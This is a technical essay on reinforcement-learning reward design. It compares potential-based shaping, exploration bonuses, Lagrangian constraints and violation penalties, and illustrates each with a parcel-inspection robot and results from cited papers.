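Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. Learner A receives shaping rewards. Learner B receives none, but each of its initial estimates is higher than A's by Φ(s). If the two have the same experiences, their errors after a step are

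- A: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)
- B: r + γ[max Q_A(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so both tables change by the same amount and the gap between them stays at Φ(s). That gap is the same for every action in a state, so any method that chooses actions by the differences between their estimates behaves identically for both learners. Such methods include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for occasional random choices, and softmax. The equivalence again requires the potential to be zero at final states, because Q-learning fixes their value at zero.

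So for these learners a potential is only a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. Wiewiora recommends that designers with a table of states enter the guess directly in the table. He suggests that shaping may still be useful where states are continuous and there is no table.

### Exploration bonuses

Some auxiliary rewards, known as *intrinsic motivation*, encourage exploration in general, for example by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Such bonuses usually depend on the agent's history, so a potential defined on the current state alone can't express them. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that these bonuses can change the optimal policies. The paper extends the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, provided that episodes end.

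*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the condition that the extended potentials must satisfy. At every step, the expected total of the shaping rewards still to come must not depend on the agent's action at that step. Forbes and colleagues' method meets this condition by subtracting all the bonuses at the last step of the episode. It works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions.

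If the parcel robot gets a bonus of 1.5 per inspection, inspecting once earns 1.5 and the delivery one step later earns 10 − 1.5/0.9, or about 8.33. The return is 1.5 + 0.9 × 8.33 = 9, the same as without the bonus. A robot that inspected forever would never reach the deduction, so the task also needs a time limit. The deduction has to offset discounting, so it grows with the length of the episode. In an episode of 50 steps, a bonus of 1.5 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 262 on the last. The return is still unchanged, but a learning algorithm has to connect that deduction with an inspection 49 steps earlier.

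A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), adds a more general method, generalized reward matching, and proves that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written in this form. It also claims that an agent cannot hack the converted bonuses once it "has converged to an optimal policy", but this protection does not extend to an agent that is still learning.

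### Cancelling bonuses only after success

ELLA, which rewards an agent for completing simpler instructions along the way, subtracts these bonuses only after successful episodes. Mirchandani and colleagues decided against subtracting them after every episode because almost every episode fails early in training. Every failed episode would then return zero, so an agent that completed a simpler instruction, such as finding a red ball, would score no better than one that completed none.

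Failed episodes therefore keep their bonuses, which have to be small enough that failure never returns more than the best policy does. If an episode lasts at most H steps, a success on the last step earns r_H and there are n simpler instructions to reward, each bonus λ has to satisfy

λ < γᴴ r_H / n

In one test environment, n was 36, and a success was worth 20 if it came immediately and 2 if it came at the last moment. Even without discounting, the bound is 2/36, or about 0.06. Designers can relax the bound if they know that a good agent finishes sooner or that fewer of the simpler instructions apply. Larger bonuses sometimes led to faster learning.

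*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea with bonuses that need less expert input. A program hides one word of the instruction at a time, as in "put the ___ ball next to the blue box". A second model, trained on examples of successful behaviour, tries to fill the gap from what the agent has done so far. If the answer is right, the agent earns a bonus that increases with the model's confidence. An instruction like this one produces only four questions, so the bound on each bonus is looser. The paper describes cancelling the bonuses after successful episodes, but its printed algorithm cancels them after every episode.

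Both methods learned faster than their baselines on several tasks in the same simulated grid of rooms, with three or four training runs per method. ELLA did not help when the simpler instruction was almost as hard as the full one, and it helped little on a task with over 1.5 million possible instructions.

Cancelling bonuses only after success weakens the guarantee of potential-based shaping. It deliberately does not preserve the ranking of policies that fail, because the bonuses left in place after failures guide the agent. The best policy is also guaranteed to stay best only if it always succeeds. Suppose that success is worth 1 and chance makes some failures unavoidable. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and earns no bonuses has an average return of 0.6. Another that succeeds 59% of the time and collects bonuses of 0.1 whenever it fails averages 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.631. The worse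 policy now has the higher return, although its bonuses are far smaller than the reward for success.

This method also does not help with a behaviour that the task reward discourages. If delivery counts as success, the parcel robot loses its inspection bonus on delivery, so its best policy is again to skip the inspection.

### Does an unchanged optimum help in practice?

All of these guarantees are about the best policy, which a training run of limited length may not find. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) make this their main objection in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. Designers add rewards to get a better policy than the task reward alone would produce in the time available, and leaving the optimum unchanged does not guarantee that. In the paper's experiments, methods with the guarantee often did worse than training on the added reward alone.

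A badly chosen potential can waste a lot of training. Suppose the parcel robot uses Q-learning with k = 100, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and fully replaces the old estimate with the new one after each step. The potential acts as an initial guess that an inspected parcel is worth 100. Each repeated inspection lowers the estimate for inspecting again by only 10%, so the robot repeats the inspection 22 times before the estimate falls below 10, the value of delivery. A designer who stopped training early would see a robot that inspects far too much, even though the best policy under the same rewards is not to inspect at all.

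Theoretical work on learning time gives a partial answer. Wiewiora draws on earlier results about tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal. The time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and actions have predictable effects. Grześ cites a related condition for algorithms that explore by assuming the best about unfamiliar states. Shaping keeps these algorithms optimistic if the potential of every state is at least as high as the best return available from it.

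In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved that suitable shaping can reduce the experience needed by an algorithm that explores by seeking novelty, without making the final policy worse. The benefit depends on how closely the designer's guess of the states' values matches the true values, but the optimal policy stays the same however poor the guess is.

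## Is a constraint just a reward with the right weight?

Potential-based shaping cannot make the parcel robot inspect, because the task reward disfavours inspection. The designer can impose the constraint B(π) ≥ 1 instead. Many algorithms handle a constraint by adding the constrained signal to the task reward and searching for the right weight, β. For most CMDPs the right weight exists, but training with it can still produce the wrong policy, so a constraint is more than a convenient way of choosing β.

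### The Lagrangian

Suppose the designer requires Bᵢ(π) ≥ dᵢ for several signals, numbered by i. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

L(π, λ) = J(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Bᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

Each λᵢ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a non-negative weight. If the multipliers are fixed, the terms λᵢdᵢ are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The remaining terms are the return for the task reward plus λᵢ times each signal. Maximising the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed weighted sum, with λ in place of β.

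Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, and let P* be the highest task return of any feasible policy. For a feasible policy, every bracket is zero or more, so its Lagrangian is at least its task return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on P* for every choice of λ. The *dual problem* is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. It has only one variable per constraint, and D is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

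For the parcel robot, J and B always add up to 10, so the Lagrangian is 10 − λ + (λ − 1)B, where B ranges from 0 (deliver at once) to 10 (inspect forever).

| Multiplier λ | Inspection return B that maximises the Lagrangian | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 10 − λ |
| Exactly 1 | Any value | 9 |
| Above 1 | 10 | 9λ |

The lowest bound, reached at λ = 1, is 9, which is also the task return of the intended optimum. *Strong duality* means that the lowest bound equals P*, as it does here. If the lowest bound is higher than P*, the difference is the *duality gap*.

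### Why constrained decision problems have no duality gap

Strong duality is normal in convex problems, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their returns. It becomes linear when we describe each policy by its occupancy measure. Take a simpler parcel robot whose state records only whether it still holds the parcel. Let x be its discounted number of inspections and y its discounted number of deliveries. The robot holds the parcel at the start, and again one step after each inspection, so the problem is to

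maximise 10y subject to x + y = 1 + 0.9x, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0

This is a *linear programme*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solution is x = 1 and y = 0.9, with a task return of 9. The corresponding policy makes the robot inspect with probability x/(x + y) = 1/1.9, or about 0.53, at every step. It has the same occupancy measure as a policy with memory that inspects once and then delivers. Csaba Szepesvári's post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure.

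Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, and if one of them has a solution, the two have the same optimal value. Here the partner is to

minimise V − λ subject to V ≥ 10, V ≥ λ + 0.9V and λ ≥ 0

V is the return from holding a parcel when each inspection earns a bonus of λ. The first two conditions restate the earlier equation V = max(10, β + 0.9V), so the dual programme is a search over bonuses. Its solution is λ = 1 and V = 10, with an objective value of 9. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) shows more generally that constraints on how often an agent visits a state or takes an action correspond to changes in its reward, and that an algorithm can learn these changes during training.

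Altman's book covers the linear programmes for finite problems, and Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that there is also no gap for undiscounted totals under suitable conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for discounted problems with continuous states and actions. Their argument has three steps:

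1. Let P(ξ) be the best task return when the required level is d + ξ instead of d. Take the best policies for two different levels.
2. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so any mixture of these two policies' measures belongs to some policy. By linearity, that policy's task return and its amount of the behaviour are mixtures in the same proportions.
3. The best return at an intermediate level is therefore at least as high as the mixture, so the graph of P has no dents. A straight line can touch it at ξ = 0 without passing below it anywhere, and the slope of that line gives the multiplier.

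For the parcel robot, P(ξ) = 9 − ξ. Requiring one more inspection lowers the task return by 1, so the multiplier is 1.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy is *strictly feasible*, meaning it exceeds every requirement. The second assumption, called Slater's condition, keeps the multipliers bounded. Suppose there is one constraint and a policy exceeds its requirement by C. At the best multiplier λ*, the policy's Lagrangian is its task return plus λ*C, which cannot be more than P*. So λ* is at most (P* − task return)/C. A robot that inspects forever has a task return of 0 and exceeds the requirement by 9, so λ* is at most (9 − 0)/9 = 1.

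A rule that the robot must never deliver an uninspected parcel has no strictly feasible policy, since the cost cannot fall below its threshold of zero. Strong duality still holds in a finite problem, because the problem is a linear programme, for which strong duality requires only that a solution exists.

The result also depends on the agent facing one set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap, in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and judges each policy by its worst case. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst case can differ between policies, so returns are no longer linear in one set of occupancy measures.

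### The monitoring problem

Strong duality guarantees that, with the right multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. For the parcel robot, though, every policy maximises the Lagrangian when λ is 1, so an algorithm using this weight could return any policy.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in an agent that has to monitor two regions, R₁ and R₂, with a third region, R₀, between them. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂. From either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Returns are long-run averages per step. One optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends exactly a third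 of its time in each region.

The weighted reward is 1 in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂, apart from a constant. Its best policies are as follows.

| Weights | Best policy for the weighted reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ at every opportunity | Half the time in R₀, so R₁ and R₂ cannot both get a third |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | No time in R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | No time in R₁ |
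| Both exactly 1 | Any policy | Every policy ties |

The paper leaves out the case where the two weights are equal and above 1. The agent then avoids R₀, and it could pick R₁ or R₂ at random at the start and stay there. Averaged over many runs this meets both requirements, but the agent spends no time in R₀, so the policy is still far from optimal. (If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent never needs to visit the region with the lower weight, and some requirement fails again.)

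The duality gap here is zero. With both multipliers at 1, every policy earns 1 per step, and subtracting the constant 2/3 leaves 1/3, which is the best possible share of time in R₀. Solving the dual problem gives the right multipliers and value but doesn't show which policy to use.

### The right policy is one of several

Proposition 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues shows that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers. This follows from strong duality: an optimal policy is feasible, so its Lagrangian is at least P*, and P* is the highest value the Lagrangian can take at those multipliers. But other policies can also reach P*. Some violate a constraint, and others satisfy it by more than necessary and lose task return. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, it must be the constrained optimum, and training on the fixed weighted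 sum works.

Ties are common because constrained problems often need a random policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and so does the weighted sum. If every solution of the constrained problem is random, then at the right weight this deterministic policy ties with those solutions on the weighted sum without solving the constrained problem.

An example from Szepesvári's post shows how much randomness can increase task return under a constraint. A task starts in a left state three times out of four and in a right state otherwise, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 in task reward but −1 on a second signal, whose average must be at least 0. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and staying on the right earns 1 on both. An agent that always moves from left to right averages −0.5 on the second signal, which breaks the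 constraint. An agent that never moves satisfies the constraint but has a task return of only 0.25. An agent that moves on one in three of its left starts averages exactly 0 on the second signal and has a task return of 0.5.

In a finite discounted problem with n constraints, some optimal policy needs to act at random in at most n states. Users may still object to random decisions, because they make a system harder to explain and hold to account. Requiring a deterministic policy, however, makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári explains that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. A designer could use such a check to decide whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is a well-known hard problem. The agent would receive a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting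 point, and its return would have to equal exactly that of an agent that comes back every N steps, where N is the number of points. A deterministic agent can achieve this only by following such a route.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that solving for the best multipliers reduces a CMDP to an unconstrained problem. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected result, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Likewise, the constrained optimum maximises the weighted objective at the best multipliers, and no change in the multipliers could lower its value.

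### Making the multipliers part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep changing the multipliers after training, while the agent is in use. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs. It trains on a wide range of multiplier values and learns to maximise the corresponding weighted reward for each, which any standard algorithm can do. When the trained agent is put to use, the multipliers start at zero. After each block of steps, a multiplier rises if the agent fell short of the corresponding requirement and falls if the agent exceeded it.

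The multiplier keeps a running record of how far behind the agent is. In the monitoring problem, time away from R₁ raises λ₁. Once λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the agent goes to R₁ and stays there until λ₁ has fallen. At any moment, its policy in R₁ is either to stay or to leave, and neither would solve the problem if the agent always followed it. In the paper's simulation, the agent nevertheless spent an average of one third of its time in R₁.

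The paper proves that such an agent meets its constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its average task reward is close to the optimum. Smaller multiplier updates bring the guaranteed reward closer to the optimum. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements of the constrained signals. In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps.

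This method never produces a single policy that a designer could save and use with fixed multipliers, so the multiplier updates have to continue for as long as the agent is in use. A designer could instead choose at random among all the policies the updates produced, but would have to store many neural networks.

The guarantee also covers only averages over time, so a parcel robot that switched in this way could still deliver some parcels uninspected.

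### When no weight makes the solution optimal

In the monitoring problem, the right policy at least ties for first place, but Ramirez and colleagues give an example from general optimisation where the solution does not. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x is between 0 and π/2 and ε is between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, the solution is the largest x allowed, arcsin ε.

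The weighted version minimises cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is broken. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0, further below the limit than necessary. At c = 1 these two points tie. For ε = 0.5, the constrained solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The slopes of the two curves there suggest a multiplier of about 0.58, but with c = 0.58 the weighted sum at that point is about 1.15, its highest value in the range, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2.

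The cause is the shape of the trade-off between cos x and sin x, whose possible outcomes form a quarter circle that bulges away from the low values we want. Minimising a fixed weighted sum can only reach points on the convex envelope, the part of the curve that a straight line can touch from below, which here is just the two ends. There is also a duality gap, since for ε = 0.5 the best lower bound is 0.5 while the true minimum is about 0.87.

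A CMDP with all policies available avoids this failure because the agent can randomise. If x = 0 and x = π/2 were two policies, an agent that chose between them by tossing a coin would average 0.5 on both quantities. This would satisfy the constraint with a cost below 0.87. Such mixtures fill in the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve.

The dents can return if the agent has fewer policies to choose from. Suppose the parcel robot has only three fixed routines and cannot choose between them at random:

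| Routine | Task return J | Inspection return B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Quick inspection | 6 | 1 | 6 + β |
| Thorough inspection | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2β |

If the designer requires B ≥ 1, the quick inspection is best. In the weighted sum, it beats no inspection only if β is above 4 and beats the thorough inspection only if β is below 2, so no value of β makes it the best choice. A robot that could choose between the other two routines by tossing a fair coin would average 7 for task reward and 1 for B, which is better than the quick inspection.

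Neural networks can also represent only some policies, but this limitation is often mild. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can imitate any policy with a total error of at most ε in the action probabilities at each state. The resulting error in the occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the duality gap shrinks as the network can imitate policies more closely. With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so the guarantee is weaker for agents that give more weight to distant rewards. It is also weak for a small network that can represent only a few kinds of behaviour.

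Ramirez and colleagues use the cosine example as the first of three arguments against fixed weights in deep learning. They report that adjusting the multiplier during training, with damping to prevent oscillation, recovered the solution for every ε they tested. For reinforcement learning with flexible random policies, this argument is the weakest of the three, because strong duality nearly removes the failure it shows and ties are the more likely problem.

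### Tuning cost and accountability

The second argument is that weights take many training runs to tune. In addition to the search that took seven runs, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts the multiplier during training, 15 reached the target. That method was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

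The paper acknowledges that a finer search between the fourteenth and fifteenth weights might well find one that works. The experiment therefore shows how narrow the useful range can be but doesn't prove that it is empty. A constrained run took about 5% longer than a run with a fixed weight in this experiment, and under 2% longer in the experiment on network size, so avoiding even one extra run would save more time than the constraint adds.

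Their third argument, about accountability, would apply even if tuning took no effort. For example, suppose developers must make a classifier treat two groups equally. They could add the gap between the groups to the training loss with a fixed weight, accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy, and report only the accuracy.

A careful team that uses a fixed weight can largely avoid this problem by publishing a limit, tuning the weight until the system meets that limit, and reporting the result. The argument is strongest against the common practice of publishing a weight without a limit.

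The paper exempts soft preferences from all three arguments, along with penalties that apply only when a requirement is violated. It also accepts that constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, and that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. Systems trained with fixed weights also have this last problem.

### Can a single reward express every goal?

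These failures are relevant to a wider dispute. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related but more ambitious claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley dispute that a single scalar reward is sufficient.

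One way to test the hypothesis is to look for tasks that no reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) does this for rewards that depend only on the agent's current situation. In one type of counterexample, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states. Suppose the parcel robot passes two checkpoints and should inspect at exactly one of them, no matter which. If its state records only which checkpoint it has reached, a reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make inspecting and skipping equally good at each checkpoint. Inspecting at both checkpoints or at neither is then optimal as well.

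The designer can solve this by including past inspections in the state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that later work by Abel's group resolves the counterexample this way.

Constraints on averages are harder to replace with a reward. They can make a random policy the only best one, which no fixed reward can do, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wide class of goals, including CMDPs, cannot in general be written as a single fixed reward.

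Bowling and colleagues set out what the reward hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observes and does. A reward of the usual kind exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth limits how preferences can change when the same event is placed before two different histories, which ensures that the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

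CMDPs can violate two of the standard axioms. *Independence* requires that if we prefer A to B, we still prefer A when we mix each in equal proportion with a third option C. Suppose A is inspecting once, B is delivering immediately, and C is inspecting three times, and the designer requires an average inspection return of at least 1. A is preferable to B because B breaks the requirement. Mixing each equally with C, which has a task return of 7.29 and an inspection return of 2.71, reverses the preference. The mixture of B and C meets the requirement, with an average inspection return of about 1.4, and its task return is about 8.6, compared with about 8.1 for the mixture of A and C.

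*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This time let A be inspecting once, B inspecting twice and C delivering immediately. Inspecting once only just meets the requirement, so mixing in even a few immediate deliveries breaks it and makes the mixture worse than B. Without them, the policy is just A, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

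Adding memory to the state doesn't fix either violation, because both concern an average over many episodes, which an agent can't determine from any single episode. The monitoring agent could use its multipliers as a memory only because its requirements applied to the average over one long run.

Bowling and colleagues neither accept nor reject the hypothesis outright. A reader who regards the axioms as conditions of rationality may conclude that a constraint on an average is not a coherent goal. Szepesvári instead takes the constraint as given and concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for such problems. Whether the reversal is reasonable depends largely on the requirement. It seems perverse for parcels, because inspecting one parcel excessively does nothing for another that nobody checked. It is reasonable for a monthly energy budget, because energy saved on one day is available on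 the next.

Szepesvári still recommends that researchers prioritise single-reward problems. Algorithms for constrained problems can reuse the methods developed for single-reward problems, as long as the weights keep adapting during training.

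## When does a constraint or penalty keep the intended optimum?

Even with the best fixed weight on an auxiliary reward, policies that violate a requirement can score as well as the intended policy. A violation penalty, which is zero whenever the agent meets the requirement, can break such ties. It never rewards the agent for exceeding the requirement, so in theory the designer only has to make it large enough.

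### When the best task policy already meets the requirement

Let v(π) be the amount by which policy π violates the requirement, and let the agent maximise J(π) − P·v(π), where P is the size of the penalty. Suppose that the best task policy, π*, meets the requirement, so v(π*) = 0. For every policy π and every P ≥ 0,

J(π) − P·v(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ J(π*) = J(π*) − P·v(π*)

π* maximises the task return J(π) and incurs no penalty. Since the penalty can only lower a policy's score, π* remains optimal however large the penalty is. π* also remains optimal under a constraint it satisfies, because no policy that the constraint allows has a higher task return.

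When one parcel in five is damaged, for example, inspecting first returns 9 and delivering at once returns 8. A penalty P for delivering an uninspected parcel lowers the 8 but not the 9, whether P is 0.1 or 1,000. A bonus for every inspection was harmless only below 1, because it also rewarded inspections the designer didn't want. A designer who doesn't know whether inspection helps with the task can therefore still require it, because if it does help, the requirement doesn't change the optimal policy.

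### When the requirement lowers the task return

The original parcel robot does best at its task by breaking the requirement, so here the size of the penalty matters. Let π° be the intended optimum, λ* the best Lagrange multiplier, and v(π) the shortfall, max(0, d − B(π)). By strong duality, no policy's Lagrangian at λ* is higher than J(π°), so

J(π) ≤ J(π°) + λ*(d − B(π)) ≤ J(π°) + λ*·v(π)

A policy can beat the intended optimum on task return only by falling short of the requirement, and it gains at most λ* per unit of shortfall. Subtracting the penalty from both ends gives

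J(π) − P·v(π) ≤ J(π°) − (P − λ*)·v(π)

If P is above λ*, every policy with a shortfall has a penalised return below J(π°), so the policies that maximise penalised return are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty *exact*. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof for convex problems in general.

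For the parcel robot with the requirement B ≥ 1, λ* is 1. The table compares a bonus of 1.5 per inspection with a penalty of 1.5 per unit of shortfall.

| Inspection return B | Task return J | With the bonus | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 8.1 | 10.95 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Unlike the return with the bonus, the penalised return peaks at B = 1, because further inspections only delay delivery.

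P must be strictly greater than λ* to guarantee the intended optimum. A theorem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also allows P = λ*, but at P = λ* = 1 the parcel robot gets the same penalised return of 9 for every B between 0 and 1, so it may still skip inspections.

The penalty needs its sharp corner at the limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties such as squared violations typically become exact only as their weight goes to infinity. With a squared shortfall, the parcel robot maximises 10 − B − P(1 − B)², which peaks at B = 1 − 1/(2P). The best B is 0.9 at P = 5 and 0.99 at P = 50, but it never reaches 1, because near the limit a squared penalty is too flat to outweigh the steady gain from skipping inspections.

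Barrier methods err in the other direction. They add a term that falls towards minus infinity as a policy approaches the limit from the permitted side, which changes the solution, as Milosevic and colleagues point out. For example, adding t·ln(B − 1) to the parcel robot's return makes the best B equal to 1 + t, so the robot inspects slightly too much unless t shrinks to zero during training.

### Penalising an average or an event

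The shortfall max(0, 1 − B(π)) depends on the policy's average over many episodes, so the designer can't subtract it from the reward at a single step. The training program has to estimate B(π), apply the weight P while the estimate is below the limit, and drop the weight once the estimate is above it.

If every parcel needs an inspection, a simpler penalty is to subtract P when the robot delivers an uninspected parcel. The state must record whether the robot has inspected the parcel. Delivering at once now returns 10 − P, inspecting once returns 9, and inspecting twice returns 8.1, so inspecting once is the only best choice for any P above 1. The program can penalise each violation as it happens because the cost is never negative and its limit is zero.

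The proof by Milosevic and colleagues assumes a strictly feasible policy. No policy is strictly feasible under this requirement, but strong duality still holds in a finite problem. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for deterministic systems, including some with continuous states, in which an agent must never enter a set of failure states. If there is a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable, any sufficiently large finite penalty ensures that every controller that is optimal under the penalty is also safe and optimal for the constrained task.

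The penalty may have to be very large if failure comes late. Suppose the parcel robot receives the penalty P only when a customer complains, k steps after an uninspected delivery. Delivering at once then returns 10 − 0.9ᵏP, so P must exceed 1/0.9ᵏ, which is about 8 for a delay of 20 steps and 194 for 50. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two causally linked failures.

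The required penalty also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned 1 for being at rest at its target position and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough, because the best policy for the task was already safe from every state in which safety was possible. When it earned 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite that could no longer avoid failure could still collect that reward before failing. When it lost reward for high speed and for using its thruster, the required penalty was 136.

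Massiani and colleagues also examine a requirement that allows some risk. In their example, a rewarding action leads to failure, and the best permitted policy takes it with probability 0.1. If every failure incurs a fixed penalty, only a penalty of 10 keeps this policy optimal, and at 10 every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same return. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to such requirements. I think this is too broad, because it applies only to penalties on every failure. A large enough penalty on risk above the permitted level would keep the best permitted policy optimal, although the program would have to estimate the risk from many episodes.

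### What kind of requirement is it?

A constraint on an average can permit behaviour the designer would never accept. These three policies all satisfy B ≥ 1 and have the highest task return the constraint allows.

| Policy | B | J | Parcels delivered uninspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect once, then deliver | 1 | 9 | None |
| Inspect with probability 10/19 at every step | 1 | 9 | 47% |
| Inspect one parcel in ten forever and deliver the rest at once | 1 | 9 | 90% |

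An algorithm that solves this constrained problem perfectly may return any of them. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of requirement. Let D be the total cost of an episode, such as the energy an electric car uses on a trip, with a limit of 10. The table applies each kind of requirement to a car that uses 5 units on half its trips and 15 on the rest. The limits on probability and excess are illustrative.

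| Requirement | Condition | Does the car meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E[D] ≤ 10 | Yes, the average is 10 |
| With a given probability | Pr(D > 10) ≤ 5% | No, the probability is 50% |
| On average excess | E[max(0, D − 10)] ≤ 1 | No, the average excess is 2.5 |
| In every episode | D ≤ 10 on every trip | No |

The car's average cost equals the limit because the short trips offset the long ones. But the average excess per trip is 2.5, counting trips under the limit as zero, so a penalty on each trip's excess enforces a stricter requirement than a penalty on the average.

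The same cancellation can happen over the course of training. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) studies a simpler problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among ready-made controllers. If the expected cost alternates between ε above and ε below the budget, the running total of the differences never exceeds ε, even though the program is over budget half the time. The excesses alone add up to εT/2 after T rounds. Methods that base the cost weight on past differences can let later rounds go over budget because earlier rounds were under it.

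Pandit and colleagues instead recompute the weight in each round. The weight is zero if the estimated cost is within budget, and otherwise just large enough to bring the cost back to the budget, up to a cap. In simulations of a quadrotor and a building, their method's total excess over the budget was 6 to 9 times lower than that of methods that carried the weight over from one round to the next. Their main guarantee still holds only on average across operating conditions within each round, but they also give a version for budgets that must hold in every condition.

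### Keeping the accumulated cost in the state

To meet a requirement in every episode, an agent generally has to know what has already happened in the episode. Suppose the parcel robot pays 20 for delivering an uninspected parcel but its state does not record inspections. All it can do is choose a probability of delivering, u, which is the same at every step. Its penalised return is

10u/(0.1 + 0.9u) − 20u

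The best u is about 0.14. The robot then inspects each parcel about six times on average, still delivers 14% uninspected, and has a task return of about 6.1. If the penalty is 100 or more, the robot never delivers. If the robot had a record of past inspections, any penalty above 1 would have produced the intended policy.

When a cost builds up gradually, the state needs to include a running total. For example, whether an electric car can take a detour depends on how much charge it has already used. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes a form of this method in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its budget. The aim is to meet the limit with probability one.

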